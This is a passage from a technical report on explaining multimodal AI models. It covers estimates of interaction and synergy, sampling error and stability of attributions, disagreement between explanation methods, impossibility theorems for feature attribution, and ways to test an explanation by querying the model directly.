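LSMI also assumes that the trained classifiers match the true distribution of the data. Yang and colleagues tested one network on Kinetic-Sounds, joining the two modalities at different depths. The total information stayed at 3.42 nats, but the estimated synergy fell from 1.45 nats when the modalities were joined at the input to 0.18 after four layers. The dataset was the same each time, so most of the estimate must reflect the network.

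The total is also suspiciously high. The maximum for 31 classes is 3.43 nats, and to come this close the network must be right on about 98% of the examples. Typical models get around 85% of the test set right, so these estimates probably describe training examples that the network had memorised.

Finally, the estimate needs the correct label. When Yang and colleagues gave one example a wrong label, its redundancy fell from 4.6 to −13.7 nats and its synergy from almost zero to −5.6. For a new prediction, nobody knows the correct label yet. An estimate that used the model's own answer instead would describe the information behind that answer, whether or not it was correct.

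### Using the decomposition in training

Noisy estimates can still be useful for sorting training data. Yang and colleagues used LSMI to divide two datasets into examples with high and low redundancy, then fine-tuned ImageBind, a model that aligns different modalities. Training on the high-redundancy examples gave 87.7% accuracy on Kinetic-Sounds, compared with 85.4% with all the data. On CREMA-D, which contains video clips of emotional speech, accuracy rose only from 79.5% to 80.1%.

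A follow-up by Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026), *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning*, builds the distinction into a model, DMIL, instead of using LSMI's numbers. DMIL splits each modality's features into those that predict the label on their own and those that don't. It separates the predictive features into a shared part and two unique parts, and combines the remaining features and their products into a synergy part. Each of the four parts produces a prediction, and a gating network sets the weight of each for a given example.

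DMIL reached 77.0% on CREMA-D, compared with 72.6% for ordinary joint training and 76.3% for the best competing method. On Kinetic-Sounds, it beat the best competitor by only 0.3 points. On artificial AND data, the share of information that was synergy, as estimated from DMIL's parts, was 61.9%, close to the true 61.7%. For a mixture of AND, OR and XOR, the estimate was 69.1% and the true share was 74.5%.

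On Kinetic-Sounds, the synergy part of DMIL received an average weight of 0.8%. This low weight doesn't imply that DMIL is nearly additive. If the gate uses both modalities, a sound can change how much weight the picture's prediction gets, so the effect of the picture depends on the sound even when the synergy part has no weight.

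## Sampling error, stability and tests of an explanation

Two people who choose the same model, output, reference input and interaction index can still get different numbers for the same prediction. They can also get the same numbers and both be wrong about the model. When people call an explanation reliable, they may mean any of four things:

- It is repeatable: computing it again gives the same result.
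- It is stable: a nearly identical input gets nearly the same explanation.
- It has the agreement of other methods.
- It is correct: it predicts what the model does when someone changes the input.

An explanation can be repeatable, stable and in agreement with another method without being correct. The combining classifier's two Shapley values of 0.4 for the skunk meme require no sampling, so they are the same every time, and LIME with equal weights agrees with them. If slightly brightening the photograph barely changes the classifier's four scores, it barely changes the explanation either. Yet the explanation doesn't show that neither part of the meme has any effect alone.

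A correct explanation can also be unstable. If a model's score jumps when a few pixels change, an accurate explanation has to jump too.

### Sampling error in an interaction

Most estimates of a pair's interaction average its joint effect over $m$ randomly drawn coalitions. If the joint effect has a standard deviation of $s$ from one coalition to another, the standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

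Halving the standard error takes four times as many coalitions. In the sarcasm detector, the joint effect of words and tone is 1 if the face is present and 0 if it is missing. If a coin toss decides whether the face is present, the standard deviation $s$ is 0.5, and 32 coalitions give a standard error of 0.09. An estimate of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.33 to 0.67.

The formula can mislead when an interaction appears in very few contexts. Suppose a detector fires only when ten features are all present. The joint effect of any pair is 1 when the other eight are present, which happens in one of 256 contexts, and 0 otherwise. A sample of 32 coalitions misses that context 88% of the time. The estimate and its estimated standard error are then both exactly 0, although the interaction is real.

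Noise in the model's outputs adds to the error. Suppose each output has independent noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The effect of a single feature combines two outputs, so its noise has a standard deviation of about $1.4\sigma$. A joint effect combines four, which raises the standard deviation to $2\sigma$.

Language models can give different answers to the same input even when they always choose the most probable next token. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, ran a model three times on the same 41 inputs with every setting fixed, and one or two answers changed each time. The answers changed because rounding depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and that order depends on how the hardware groups requests. At that rate, if the changes are independent, the chance that at least one of four answers changes is between 9%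 and 18%.

Retraining is a separate issue because it produces a different model. For example, retraining LXMERT with a new seed changed almost a quarter of its labels on T-VIS.

### When noise looks like strength

Wang and Wang say that 32 to 128 coalitions are enough for stable estimates with MultiSHAP. The algorithm as written uses about a quarter of these coalitions for any one pair, so each estimate averages about 8 to 32 joint effects. They give no standard errors for single examples, so the calculations below are this report's inferences from their method.

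Errors that would cancel in an ordinary sum accumulate in a sum of absolute values. If every true interaction is zero and the errors follow a bell curve, the average absolute value of each estimate is 0.8 standard errors. For the question "Are both dogs white?", the published total interaction strength is 79.4. If the four words are the only text features, there are 196 word-patch pairs, and noise alone would produce this total if each estimate had a standard error of about 0.5. With 32 joint effects per pair, a standard error that large requires the joint effects to vary by about 2.9 points between coalitions. A table of standard errors would show whether they do.

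The strongest pairs need particular caution. If the true values behind 392 estimates were all zero, about 20 estimates would still fall outside their own 95% range around zero, and the largest would typically be about three standard errors from zero. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% requires a threshold of about 3.8 standard errors.

Symmetric noise contributes equally to positive and negative values, so if every true interaction were zero, the synergy ratio (the positive share of the total strength) would be close to 0.5. With $N$ independent estimates, the ratio's standard deviation would be about $0.63/\sqrt N$, or 0.03 for 392 pairs.

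The ratios in Wang and Wang's ten published examples range from 0.41 to 0.62. The estimates behind each ratio aren't independent, because the same coalitions supply the values for many pairs. If their errors were uncorrelated, the standard deviation would be 0.03 and both extremes would look significant. An average correlation of only 0.02 would triple the standard deviation to 0.09, and neither extreme would be significant. Noise also pulls the estimated ratio towards 0.5 when the true ratio is unbalanced, so an estimate near 0.5 doesn't show that positive and negative interactions are balanced.

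The published dataset averages have error estimates, such as 0.515 ± 0.005 for everyday questions over three random seeds, but these give little information about any one example. Averaging over 500 examples shrinks independent errors by a factor of 22, so an average can be steady to within 0.005 while single ratios vary by 0.1.

An error bar for a single ratio must account for the correlations between pairs. The simplest method is to repeat the whole calculation with new coalitions, perhaps ten times, and report the spread. Resampling whole coalitions from those already used is faster because it requires no new model runs. To see what ratios noise alone would produce, one can reverse the sign of every joint effect from a randomly chosen half of the coalitions, recalculate the ratio, and repeat many times.

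Splitting the set of coalitions into two halves avoids the problem with absolute values when measuring interaction strength. One half determines the sign of each interaction, and the other half measures its size in that direction. If the true interactions are zero and the halves are independent, this measure averages zero.

### Small changes to the input

Lin and colleagues begin with earlier experiments in which tiny changes to an image altered its heatmap substantially but left the prediction the same. They then prove limits on how much an explanation based on removing features can change. Their main assumption is that the model's output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance the input moves.

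If fixed values or marginal samples replace the missing features, the score of any masked input also changes by at most $L$ per unit. A Shapley value averages differences between two masked scores, so it changes by at most $2L$ per unit. Their results cover single features, but the same reasoning gives a limit of $4L$ for a joint effect, which combines four scores. The limit falls to $2L$ if the features are a whole image and a whole text, the references are fixed, and only the image changes, because two of the four scores then don't involve the image.

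With conditional sampling, the limit for a masked score rises from $L$ to

$$L+2BM$$

where $B$ is the largest absolute output and $M$ limits how fast the distribution of the missing features can change as the visible features change. For two standardised, normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.99, Lin and colleagues' formula gives an $M$ of about 5. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, the limit is then about $L+10$. Conditional sampling can therefore make an explanation more sensitive to small changes in the input.

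These worst-case limits are useful only when $L$ is small. A network that changes its answer after an invisible change to an image has a large $L$. Replacing a word with a synonym can also move the input far in embedding space, so the limits permit a large change in the explanation even though the meaning is the same.

Stability can be measured directly by searching for the largest change in an explanation when the input changes by up to a given distance. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls this max-sensitivity. A method that gives every input the same heatmap gets a perfect score of zero, so the survey distinguishes max-sensitivity from infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the actual change.

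Another check is to replace the network's weights with random ones. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't be describing what the network learned. Guided backpropagation, a popular heatmap method, fails this check, but passing it doesn't guarantee that an explanation is right.

Measured stability also depends on the explanation method. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that stability varied by only 1.3% between methods for the image network DenseNet201, but worsened by 17.3% for another, InceptionV3.

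### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They then compared six methods on tables, news text and photographs.

For news text, they took the top 11 words from each method and counted how often two methods put the same word in the same position. The share of matching positions was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure is strict, since two lists with the same words shifted by one place would score zero. But two random rankings of a typical 44-word text would score about 0.02, which means many pairs agreed on exact positions only a little more often than chance.

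For photographs, the agreement between explanation methods depended on the features they scored. LIME and KernelSHAP (a regression that estimates Shapley values) had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored the same image regions, while two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

The 0.90 is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks, because both methods fit additive explanations to masked images and so miss interactions.

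Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function $1-e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$. Its slope there is 0.034, so a gradient method makes the feature look almost irrelevant. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, so a method that measures the change from a reference of 0 makes the feature look decisive. Both numbers are correct, since the first describes the effect of a tiny change to the input and the second describes the effect of removing the feature.

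Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices like these, including the reference and the set of perturbations. A difference between two methods should therefore count as an error only if both use the same output, features, reference and index. In that case, at least one method has too few samples or a mistake in its calculation.

Practitioners rarely have a formal procedure for resolving conflicts between explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they resolve such conflicts. In 86% of the answers, people either described a rule of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they did not know.

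Developers can also make agreement between explanation methods part of a model's training objective, as in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023). The resulting model may be easier to explain, but the agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are correct.

Krishna and colleagues used only models that take one kind of input. Explanations of multimodal models can disagree for additional reasons, such as whether a method includes interactions within the text. As described earlier, this is one reason two interaction methods for CLIP ranked in one order on the pointing game and in the opposite order on the insertion and deletion curves.

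### Comparing an explanation with chance

If removing the highlighted words lowers the score a lot, that is weak evidence for an explanation, because removing almost any words might lower it as much. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) therefore compares each explanation with random sets of the same number of words.

They keep the words that the explanation ranks highest, usually the top 20%, and delete the rest. The share of the original score that survives is

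$$\text{NSR}=\frac{s(\text{kept words})-s(\varnothing)}{s(x)-s(\varnothing)}$$

where $s(x)$ is the score of the full text and $s(\varnothing)$ is the score of an empty one. They repeat this with 50 random sets. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, and the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random sets that do at least as well}}{50+1}$$

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, which preserves 79% of the increase over the empty text. If this pair beats 46 of 50 random pairs, its win rate is 92%, but its p-value is 5/51, or 0.098. A five-word sentence has only ten pairs of words, so even the best pair has a one-in-ten chance of being picked at random, and an input this short can't provide strong evidence for one explanation.

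Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models on four English tasks with two attribution methods. In 18 of the 56 combinations, the average win rate under deletion was below 50%, so the explanations did worse than random words. Three of the 18 were close to chance, between 48.7% and 49.6%, while nine were below 45%. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which often ranked words like "a" at the start of a sentence above the adjectives that conveyed the sentiment.

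The result also depends on whether the other words are deleted or replaced with words from other examples. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention-based explanations for Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with replacement. For Qwen on the same task, the rates were 77.3% and 77.5%, which is much better evidence that the explanations identify important words.

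These tests cover only text and test sets of words rather than interactions. A set can beat every random set because its words have large separate effects. To test a claimed interaction, one has to compare the joint effect of the chosen pair with the joint effects of random pairs.

Besides random sets, a constant answer is a useful comparison. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) tests how well attribution methods identify whether sound or video matters more for each word that a model generates. It determines the correct answer by obscuring each modality in turn. Attention-based methods were right for 85% to 86% of words, but always answering "video" was right for 85%. If accuracy is averaged across the two groups of words, those that depend more on sound and those that depend more on video, a constant answer scores 50%. On that measure, a method called MALT scored 76%, with 97%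 on the video group but only 54% on the sound group.

### Claims about a missing modality

Some models can describe their own reliance on an input, and adding or removing that input tests the description directly. Javadov and colleagues gave ten vision-language models only part of the evidence for a question. Each model answered, predicted what it would answer with the missing part restored, and stated whether the evidence it had was sufficient. The researchers then restored the missing part.

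| Task | Answers predicted to change (median) | Answers that changed (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres, from plot and poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Symmetry of a function, from formula and graph | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow in a network, from table and drawing | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions, from two sets of cameras | 1.8% | 28.7% |

In 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, more answers changed than the models had predicted. In the other two, no answers changed.

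The 70.1% for film genres partly reflects strict marking, since adding or dropping a single genre counts as a change. Under a looser rule, which treats two lists as the same if they overlap by at least 75%, the rate for the eight open-weight models was 62.9%, against a predicted 6.5%. The prompt also said that the expected response was to repeat the current answer if the missing part would add nothing. Removing this hint raised the predicted rate for two models from 10.3% to 32.0%, still far below their actual rate of 68.8%.

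Asking for a self-description also changes the model's behaviour. It altered more than half of the film-genre answers even when the inputs stayed the same. Javadov and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with answers from the plain prompt only, and 60.6% still changed.

When the models had both inputs, their descriptions overstated how often one would have been enough. For film genres, the descriptions implied that in 14.3% of cases neither input alone would give the same answer, but the true figure was 38.0%. The 38.0% doesn't measure interaction, because even when the inputs' effects simply add, both may be needed for the score to pass a threshold.

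*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) ran a similar test on a model that predicts whether patients with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Kamalov took 307 patients with complete records and hid every combination of four costly modalities: MRI, amyloid PET (a brain scan), spinal fluid measurements and genotype.

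A model still needs an input in place of a hidden modality, and Shapley values can attribute part of the prediction to that substitute, an effect Kamalov calls phantom attribution. With reference values drawn from other patients, hidden modalities received 12% to 23% of the total absolute attribution, depending on how the model handled missing data.

Filling a missing modality with its average gave it an attribution of exactly zero when the reference was also the average, because the substitute and the reference were then identical. With the other reference, the same method gave missing modalities an attribution of 17.8%.

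Phantom attribution can correctly describe the calculation, since the substitute is a real input to the model. It misleads when a doctor takes it as evidence about the patient. A small attribution for a missing PET scan doesn't mean the scan would be uninformative.

Kamalov also had language models turn the attributions into written reports for doctors. The reports sometimes stated whether obtaining a missing test would change the prediction by at least 10 percentage points. Three open-weight models got 27% to 41% of these statements right, depending on the prompt. Their accuracy rose to 69% when a program checked each claim against the result of restoring the test and returned wrong claims for revision. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 81.5% with a structured template and 99.9% with checking.

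Across all the prompts, a constant baseline that always says the test would not change the prediction would have been right for about 74% of the open-weight models' statements and 83% of Claude's. Only the 99.9% figure is clearly better than this baseline, and it comes from running the prediction model with the missing test restored, which isn't possible for a patient who never had the test. Someone could instead run the model with a range of plausible test results to see how much the prediction might change, but this would not show the actual change.

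### Checking one explanation

Anyone who can run a model repeatedly can test a claim about one prediction without relying on the method that produced it. Suppose an explanation attributes the skunk meme's score of 0.9 to an interaction between the word "smell" and the skunk. The following checks take fewer than 3,000 runs:

1. Write the claim as a number. It should name the output and its scale, the features, the reference, and the interaction index and its order. "The skunk and the caption interact strongly" is too vague to fail a test.

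2. Run the unchanged meme ten times. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, a joint effect from four single runs has noise of 0.04. Average repeated runs until the noise is much smaller than the claimed effect.

3. Score the full meme, the text alone, the image alone and neither, and calculate the joint effect. If it is close to zero, the interactions of individual words and regions may still have cancelled out, so this result alone can't refute a claim about one pair.

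4. Repeat the calculation with 20 captions and 20 photographs from other memes as replacements. Use each caption with the original photograph, each photograph with the original caption, and the replacements together in 20 random pairs. With the original meme, this takes 61 runs and gives 20 joint effects. If their sign varies, the claim depends on the replacement.

5. Measure the joint effect of "smell" and the skunk on 32 new coalitions, drawn with the weights of the index in the claim. This takes 128 runs. Do the same for 19 random pairs of a word and an image region, which takes another 2,432. If the claimed pair has a larger joint effect than all 19, the p-value is 1/20. Report the average and its standard error as well, since a tiny effect can still beat 19 smaller ones.

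6. Use the explanation to predict the scores of 50 new inputs with one or two features missing and 50 with about half missing, then run the model on them. Report the errors for the two groups separately, and compare them with the errors of a constant prediction and of an additive explanation. An explanation with interactions that predicts no better than an additive one hasn't justified its extra terms.

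7. Make a small change that preserves the meaning, such as saving the photograph at slightly lower quality, and recompute both the explanation and the joint effect of the pair. If only the explanation changes, the explanation method is unstable. If both change, the model itself is sensitive to the edit.

8. Replace the skunk with roses and keep the caption, then keep the skunk and change the caption to a remark about how skunks smell. These edits produce ordinary memes instead of grey patches and broken sentences. If the score stays near 0.9 when roses replace the skunk, the classifier didn't need the skunk to reach that score, however strongly the explanation highlights it.

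## The argument that attributions cannot settle how a model behaves

Replacing the skunk with roses tests a claim about the meme by running the model on a new input. Many users of explanations skip this test and try to infer the result from the attributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) mentions researchers studying eligibility rules for cancer trials who took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, which compares the risk of death between treatment groups. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such inferences are not guaranteed to be correct in general.

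### What the theorem assumes

Suppose a user wants to know how a model's output responds when one feature moves a short distance from its present value. The user has two possible answers in mind, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". The theorem has six premises:

- The attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the reference inputs. This property is called completeness.
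- If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. This is called linearity.
- The class of possible models is rich. It includes models that behave in either way near the input and continue in straight pieces elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size can.
- The reference has some weight outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. A black picture usually meets this condition.
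- The user sees only the attributions.
- The user's method has to work for every model in the class.

Integrated gradients (for reasonably smooth models) and SHAP with marginal sampling satisfy the first two premises.

Let sensitivity be the lowest chance, over all models whose output falls, that the user answers "falls". Let specificity be the lowest chance, over all models whose output rises, that the user answers "rises". The conclusion is

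$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

A coin toss scores 0.5 on each, and always answering "falls" scores 1 and 0. No test based on the attributions is guaranteed to do better.

The proof uses two models with the same attributions, one rising and one falling near the input. However the user uses those attributions, the chance $q$ of answering "falls" is the same for both models, so sensitivity is at most $q$ and specificity is at most $1-q$. Bilodeau and colleagues construct such a pair by fixing each model's behaviour near the input and adjusting the function further away until its average over the reference gives the attribution they want. This works for any attribution, so a feature with an attribution of zero may matter a great deal near the input, and one with a large attribution may have no effect there.

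### Equal attributions and opposite slopes

Suppose two classifiers respond only to a photograph's brightness, measured from 0 to 1. One returns the brightness itself. The other returns three times the brightness if it is 0.3 or less, and 1.2 minus the brightness if it is higher. The photograph has a brightness of 0.6, and the reference is black.

| Brightness | Rising classifier | Peaked classifier |
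|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 (photograph) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Brightness has an attribution of 0.6 in both classifiers, yet making the photograph slightly brighter raises one classifier's score and lowers the other's. Showing the prediction as well wouldn't help the user tell the classifiers apart, since both give the photograph a score of 0.6.

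With only one feature, neither classifier can contain an interaction, so this problem is separate from the one in the skunk meme, where scoring all four versions distinguished the combining classifier from the adding one. The only coalitions here are the photograph and the black picture, and the classifiers agree on both, so no explanation computed from those scores can tell the classifiers apart. Masking compares the photograph only with black, but the user is asking about a slightly brighter photograph.

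### Average cases and trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues present a theorem about averages and a set of experiments. These respond to the objection that the worst case may be rare, since nobody trains a network to defeat an explanation.

The theorem concerns models of the form $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $n\ge2$ and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x=1$, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for 25% to 50% of models if the average of $x^n$ over the reference is between 1/2 and 1. For example, suppose $n=2$, $a=1$ and the reference is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability. The output is 0 at $x=1$ and 0.64 on average over the reference, so the attribution is −0.64, but the slope is +1. With $n=2$ and this reference, the signs disagree for about 31% of models.

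However, the proof also requires the reference to average zero, a condition missing from the theorem. If the reference is the single value 0.9, the signs disagree for only about 1% of models. How often an attribution misleads about small changes therefore depends heavily on how far away the reference is.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tabular (including credit approvals and wine origins) and three made up of small images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction. They then checked whether the attributions predicted which direction gave the higher output and whether the output varied unusually much.

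SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, three local methods sometimes did much better: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and a version of LIME fitted to small changes in the input. On images, all the methods were close to random guessing.

The results on tabular data are good evidence that the problem affects ordinary trained networks. The image results matter less, because each feature was a single pixel and few people need to know what happens when one pixel gets 10% brighter. Both tests also measure the effects of small changes, which SHAP isn't designed to do, so a poor score doesn't mean its Shapley values are wrong. None of the datasets combined modalities.

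### Loosening the premises

Gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients show whether a feature matters within a small enough neighbourhood, but how small depends on the model. For example, the function $kx^2$ has a slope of zero at $x=0$ for every $k$, but moving $x$ to 0.1 raises the output by 0.01 if $k$ is 1 and by 10 if $k$ is 1,000. No fixed distance works for all differentiable models, so a user also needs to know how quickly the slope can change.

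Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it can rule out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone leaves possible. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general but informative if the slope is bounded and can change only at a limited rate. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees unless their depth has a known limit. Collecting any finite number of additional explanations doesn't help.

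SHAP is uninformative even for additive models built from trees of unlimited depth, although it recovers each feature's contribution exactly in them. As in the brightness example, interactions are not the cause. By contrast, a rule that holds for every input in a region is informative for trees of any depth.

These results depend on a strict standard of evidence. An uninformative explanation can't rule out any behaviour with certainty, but it may still be evidence against some. An explanation counts as informative even if it excludes only a behaviour that nobody cares about. A trained network's known size limits the functions it can compute, but that limit may exclude very little. Günther and colleagues prove their theorems for tabular data and leave text and other modalities for later work. They still consider explanations useful for exploring data and debugging code.

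The theorem doesn't limit what users can infer from evidence besides attributions, such as test results and their knowledge of the subject. Users could also distinguish the two classifiers by changing the reference. With a brightness of 0.5 as the reference, the rising classifier's attribution is 0.1 and the peaked classifier's is −0.1. But this works because the new reference is close to the photograph, so the attribution directly tests the effect of a small change.

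Bilodeau and colleagues do not prove their result for SHAP with conditional sampling. They expect a similar result there but say it would need a different proof. Their theorem also assumes continuous features. They think it would extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but a feature that records only whether a word is present has no nearby values over which to examine the model's behaviour.

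### Do explanations with pairs escape?

Bilodeau and colleagues don't discuss interaction indices, but part of the answer follows from their proof. The models they construct are additive, so with a fixed reference or marginal sampling, all four interaction indices described earlier give every pair zero and each single feature its Shapley value. A user who also sees the values for pairs gets the same zeros for the rising model and the falling one. Adding larger groups of features doesn't distinguish the models either, so explanations with interactions have no better guarantee for questions about small changes.

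Attributions do better on questions about removing features. If the features are a whole text and a whole image, an explanation with a starting level, a term for each feature and a term for the pair reproduces all four masked scores. It therefore gives the model's score when the chosen reference replaces either feature. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the explanation already contains the scores that the user is asking about.

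Replacing the skunk with roses is a different kind of change from masking. Two flexible classifiers can agree on all four masked versions of the meme and still disagree about the version with roses. Explanations that include pairs plausibly give better guesses about such edits in trained networks, since Butler and colleagues found them more faithful to CLIP on masked inputs. But masking covers parts of a photograph with grey patches and doesn't add new objects, so this remains a conjecture until someone tests it on realistic edits.

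### Rankings that change with retraining

A second impossibility result concerns models that someone trains more than once. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance to a model. They want a ranking to be faithful, meaning that it matches the order of importance in the model at hand. They also want it to be stable, meaning the same for every retrained copy, and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order. (This is unrelated to the completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.)

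Suppose one copy relies more on the image and another more on the text. A stable and complete ranking must put the same modality first for both copies, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

Paired modalities make this situation likely because a caption often repeats what its photograph shows. Suppose the image and the text each supply the same evidence, with a strength of 1. A network can weight them 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.1 and 0.9. The output for every real pair is 1 either way, so both sets of weights are equally accurate, and the random seed may determine which set the network learns. With a reference of zero, the attributions to image and text are 0.9 and 0.1 in one network and 0.1 and 0.9 in the other, although neither network has an interaction between the two inputs.

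Günther and colleagues prove a related result for two features that are always equal. In this case, SHAP with marginal sampling is uninformative even for simple step functions, because it depends on outputs for pairs of unequal values, which never occur in the data.

Caraker and colleagues prove the contradiction at the centre of their paper, and the proof checker Lean has verified the proof. But the proof starts from the assumption that some copies order the features one way and some the other. They derive this assumption for exchangeable features, meaning that swapping the features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged and turns any model into another model of the same class. Photographs and captions don't meet this condition, since a caption can't go into an image encoder. The paper's broader claim, that ordinary training makes reversals inevitable for correlated features, uses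 a step they call informal, and they describe an extension to very wide neural networks as conjectural.

Their experiments also show that correlation alone is not enough to make retrained models disagree about the order of two features. At a correlation of 0.7, the models disagreed 53% of the time when the features had equal effects, but never when the effects differed by 0.2. At a correlation of 0.95, they still disagreed 27% of the time when the effects differed by 1. The results for a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 are inconsistent, with 48% disagreement in one experiment and none in another.

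Evidence from neural networks supports the same conclusion, but less directly. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart recordings, attribution maps from equally capable networks trained with different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52. This shows that retraining can change explanations considerably, but not that attribution shifted between correlated features. Testing for such a shift in a model of images and captions would require retraining it.

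Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging importance scores over about 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the order is unclear. This suits a researcher who wants to know what a training procedure tends to learn. It is less useful to a doctor with a prediction from one network, because the average may not describe that network. The doctor needs an explanation that is faithful to the network in use, even if it does not fit the retrained models.

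### State the question, then query the model

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should define a problem formally before designing a method to solve it. One of their examples is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Because blood pressure also rises with age, a good model may use age to correct the reading.

In a simplified version, the reading is the sum of a disease-related part and an unrelated age-related part, and the model subtracts the age-related part. Whether age "matters" then depends on the question:

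| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is age associated with the disease? | No |
| Does the output change if someone edits only the age in the record? | Yes |
| Would the output change if the patient were older? | No, because the reading would rise by the amount the model subtracts |

Age generally gets a non-zero attribution in this model, which is correct for the question about editing the record but misleading for the other two. Running the model on an edited record answers the editing question, while the others require knowing how age, blood pressure and the disease are related in patients.

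Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend starting from a concrete task. Once the task specifies which inputs matter, a user can run the model on them. For the two brightness classifiers, the user needs only one slightly brighter copy of the photograph.

Questions about a whole range of inputs take more queries. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 for each unit a feature moves, and the user wants to know whether it rises by 0.01 or more somewhere within a range of 0.05 or doesn't change at all. Three evenly spaced queries are enough for one feature. If ten features can change together, a grid with three values for each takes 59,049 queries.

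Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 random queries give a 90% chance of finding an effect in the same ten-feature problem. Their formula does not account for effects confined to a corner of the range, which would take about 22 million random queries to find with the same probability. They also prove that the worst-case number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, whichever method the user chooses.

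These guarantees require a known limit on how fast the output can change, which is hard to establish for a large network. Without one, a user can still test particular edits, such as altering the roses or replacing the caption, as in the checks described earlier. Each result is exact for the input tested, apart from any noise in the model's output, but does not guarantee how the model behaves on inputs between those tested.
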